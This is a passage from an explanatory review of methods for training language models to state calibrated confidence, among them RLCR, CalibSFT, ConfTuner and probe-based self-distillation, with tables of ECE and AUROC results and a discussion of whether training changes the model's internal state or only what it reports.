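The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the score closest to $p$, such as 67 percent when $p$ is two-thirds. Training needs only one answer per question and a label for whether it was right. Performance levelled off after about 2,000 questions, which took four minutes of training on four graphics processors.

In reinforcement learning, the model can learn to answer better at the same time. A method called RLCR gives each response the reward $y-(c-y)^2$. If the model reports $c=p$, the expected reward is

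$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

This grows with $p$, so the model can't gain by giving a deliberately bad answer and honestly reporting zero confidence in it.

### Scores that the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence score only if the model states that score during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, from September 2026, argues that this limits methods like RLCR. The three reasoning models it examined stated confidence below 50 percent in fewer than 5 percent of their responses, and their scores were high even for wrong answers.

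If $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating score $i$, $u_i$ is its expected reward and $J$ is the average reward over all scores, then training pushes the logit of that score by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the logit. A score that the model states once in 1,000 responses therefore gets a hundredth of the push of an equally good score that it states once in ten. In one test, Qwen3-8B still used its three favorite scores for about two-thirds of its responses after RLCR. Xi and colleagues also tried a reward of this kind on Qwen3-14B. Over 437 training steps, average stated confidence stayed between 91 and 93 percent while accuracy varied between 69 and 81 percent, though they did little tuning of the method.

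The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model first answers each mathematics problem 50 times. If a share $q$ of those answers is right, each answer gets the target confidence

$$c^*=0.5\,q+0.5\,y$$

With $q=0.6$, right answers get a target of 0.80 and wrong ones 0.30, so the average is still 0.60. The first half of the formula teaches the model how hard the problem is, and the second teaches it to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In a smaller test on mathematics, this mixture gave an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.733 for targets based only on $q$ and 0.681 for targets based only on $y$.

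The researchers then train the model on equal numbers of examples for every target score, because otherwise 61 percent of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns confidence from all the answers, but it learns reasoning only from the correct ones so that it doesn't copy bad solutions. After CalibSFT and RLCR together, the three most common confidence scores made up 21 percent of responses on mathematics.

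### Training a model to state its probe's score

Xi and colleagues, also in September 2026, took the target from the model's hidden states. They trained a linear probe on Qwen3-14B to predict correctness from the last token before the final answer, after the model finished reasoning. The model then wrote 20 reasoned answers to each of 15,000 trivia questions, and a program replaced every confidence score in those answers with the probe's score.

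In one example, the model was asked which British city became a European City of Culture in 1990. It answered York, when the correct answer was Glasgow, and put its confidence at 85 percent. The probe gave 66 percent, so the program wrote 66 into both the reasoning and the final line but left the answer as York.

For each question, a second model kept one answer whose tone fitted the new number. The researchers then trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of these answers. This method is called self-distillation because a model learns from its own output. The trained model states its confidence in words, so anyone reading its output can see that confidence without the probe.

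### What changed, on familiar and new tasks

The table shows each result before and after training. The familiar tasks are the kind used in training: multi-step factual questions for ConfTuner, mathematics for RLCR and CalibSFT, and trivia for self-distillation. The new tasks are other question sets, which differ by method.

| Method and model | Tasks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
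| ConfTuner, Llama 3.1 8B | Familiar | 36% → 33% | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.74 |
| | New | 66% → 64% | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| RLCR, Qwen3-8B | Familiar | 59% → 65% | 0.34 → 0.14 | 0.72 → 0.82 |
| | New | 45% → 44% | 0.47 → 0.31 | 0.66 → 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, Qwen3-8B | Familiar | 59% → 59% | 0.34 → 0.14 | 0.72 → 0.80 |
| | New | 45% → 46% | 0.47 → 0.25 | 0.66 → 0.61 |
| CalibSFT then RLCR, Qwen3-8B | Familiar | 59% → 67% | 0.34 → 0.09 | 0.72 → 0.86 |
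| | New | 45% → 46% | 0.47 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.71 |
| Self-distillation, Qwen3-14B | Familiar | 73% → 75% | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.83 → 0.93 |
| | New | 26% → 28% | 0.54 → 0.11 | 0.72 → 0.78 |

AUROC rose in every case on familiar tasks, so the training did more than rescale confidence. Accuracy hardly changed, except where the training also rewarded correct answers. Rewarding only correct answers didn't fix Qwen3-8B's confidence, which had an ECE of 0.32 on mathematics and 0.52 on the new tasks.

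On new tasks, CalibSFT alone cut the ECE almost in half but made the ranking worse, so judging a correction by its ECE can be misleading. Adding RLCR improved the ranking, but the combination's Brier score of 0.232 was only modestly better than the 0.248 that would come from giving every answer a confidence of 46 percent. RLCR alone scored 0.311, which was worse than using that constant.

Self-distillation does better by this standard on two of its three new question sets. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the trained model got under 8 percent right. Its Brier score there was 0.105, worse than the roughly 0.070 that a constant forecast at its accuracy would have scored.

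ConfTuner's results also depend on the model and the training questions. On the familiar task, it lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5 7B only from 0.63 to 0.42. Llama's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.04 to 0.10 when Li and colleagues trained it on school arithmetic instead of factual questions.

### The order transfers better than the scale

An experiment by Xi and colleagues separates rescaling from re-ranking almost directly. They compared training on the probe's scores with training on the fraction of the model's 20 answers to each question that were correct. They then built two hybrids, each ranking the training examples by one kind of label but taking its numbers from the other.

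| Order taken from | Numbers taken from | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, new questions | AUROC, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share right | Share right | 0.096 | 0.228 | 0.745 |
| Share right | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 | 0.751 |
| Probe | Share right | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.759 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

Replacing only the confidence scores, while keeping the answers in the same order from least to most confident, halved the expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA but did not reduce it on new questions. Changing that order lowered the ECE on new questions from 0.228 to 0.145.

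This is a little surprising, because the share of right answers is the more accurate label. With ten answers per question, that share differed from the model's true accuracy by about 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the average probe score. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the probe's order because that order comes from information in the hidden state, whereas some of the variation in the share of right answers can only be memorized. Their data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Most of the gain came from questions the models almost never got right, where training on the probe's order taught them to state lower confidence.

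The probe was much weaker at comparing answers to the same question. On questions where the model gave both right and wrong answers, the probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one 65 percent of the time. Training on each question's average probe score, used for every answer to that question, gave an ECE of 0.099 on new questions, slightly better than training on separate scores. The repaired report therefore seems to reflect mostly whether the model knows this kind of thing, and much less whether the particular answer is right.

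### Mistakes that survive training

Xi and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B for confident misconceptions by asking it 1,502 multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model favored the same wrong option in every order, its stated confidence averaged 89 percent, the probe gave 67 percent, and a model trained on probe scores stated 69 percent. When it favored the right option in every order, the figures were 94, 91 and 91 percent.

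Unlike sampling agreement, a probe could in principle have detected these mistakes. This probe gave somewhat lower scores to answers that were nearly always wrong, but the scores still rated those answers as more likely right than wrong. The average probe score was 71 percent on training questions that the model never answered correctly.

The scale can also fail when the subject changes. Xi and colleagues applied the trivia probe unadjusted to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864 against 0.638 for stated confidence, but its ECE was 0.398. The model got 94 percent of these answers right, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.06 of the ECE. The probe had learned its scale on trivia questions, which the model answered less accurately, and its scores were far too low for mathematics.

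The model trained on trivia probe scores also ranked its MATH-500 answers well (0.872), and its ECE was only 0.053. But it got 90 percent of the answers right, so high confidence would have been fairly well calibrated even if it didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### What training does to the instrument

Suppose a low probe score is four times as likely for a wrong answer as for a right one, and so is low stated confidence. If their errors are independent, two low scores multiply the odds of a mistake by 16. But if the model learned to state the probe's score as its confidence, the second score adds almost no information, and the odds are multiplied by only about four.

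Xi and colleagues measured how closely trained models' stated confidence followed the probe's scores. On TriviaQA, averaged by question, the correlation was 0.77 for a model trained to repeat the original stated scores and 0.91 for the model trained on the probe's scores. The higher correlation shows that the training worked, but it isn't evidence that the probe is right.

Training can also make the confidence levels within a single response agree. Qwen3-14B sometimes mentions a confidence level in its reasoning before giving its final score. After ConfTuner training, which adjusts only the final score, the two differed by more than 20 points in 28 percent of those responses, compared with 0.5 percent in the original model. In one case the reasoning ended at about 60 percent and the final score was 20. With self-distillation the figure was only 0.1 percent, because the training examples had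 the same number in both places. ConfTuner's final scores still ranked answers to new questions better than self-distillation's did (0.815 against 0.783).

Ratings can also score better without reporting a model's confidence more faithfully. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to rate answers written by GPT-4o. Over five sets of questions, Llama's ratings had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Llama can't read GPT-4o's hidden states, so its ratings can't be reports of GPT-4o's confidence. A model trained on answers labeled right or wrong might likewise rate its own answers by learning what mistakes look like.

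Training may also change the state that a probe reads. Li and colleagues tested whether a simple readout would do as well as ConfTuner by leaving Llama unchanged and training only a linear layer on its last hidden state. The best version had an average AUROC of 0.656, against 0.674 for ConfTuner. They suggest that ConfTuner teaches the model to keep more information about its confidence in the last hidden state. If so, ConfTuner changes the model's internal confidence as well as its report, but they didn't check this with a new probe.

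A search found no studies that refit a probe after this kind of training. Xi and colleagues compare the trained model with a probe on the original model's hidden states, but the trained model started from a different checkpoint. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* rechecks token probability after training and finds that it improved along with stated confidence. But it takes this probability from the digits of the confidence score, not from the answer, so the two measures were bound to change together.

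A proper test would run the old probe on the trained model and also fit a new one, using questions that were not used in the training. If the old probe worked as well as before, the training probably changed the report and left the state mostly unchanged. If only the new probe worked, the information would still be there in a different form. If the new probe worked better than the old one had before training, that would suggest the model had gained information about its own mistakes.
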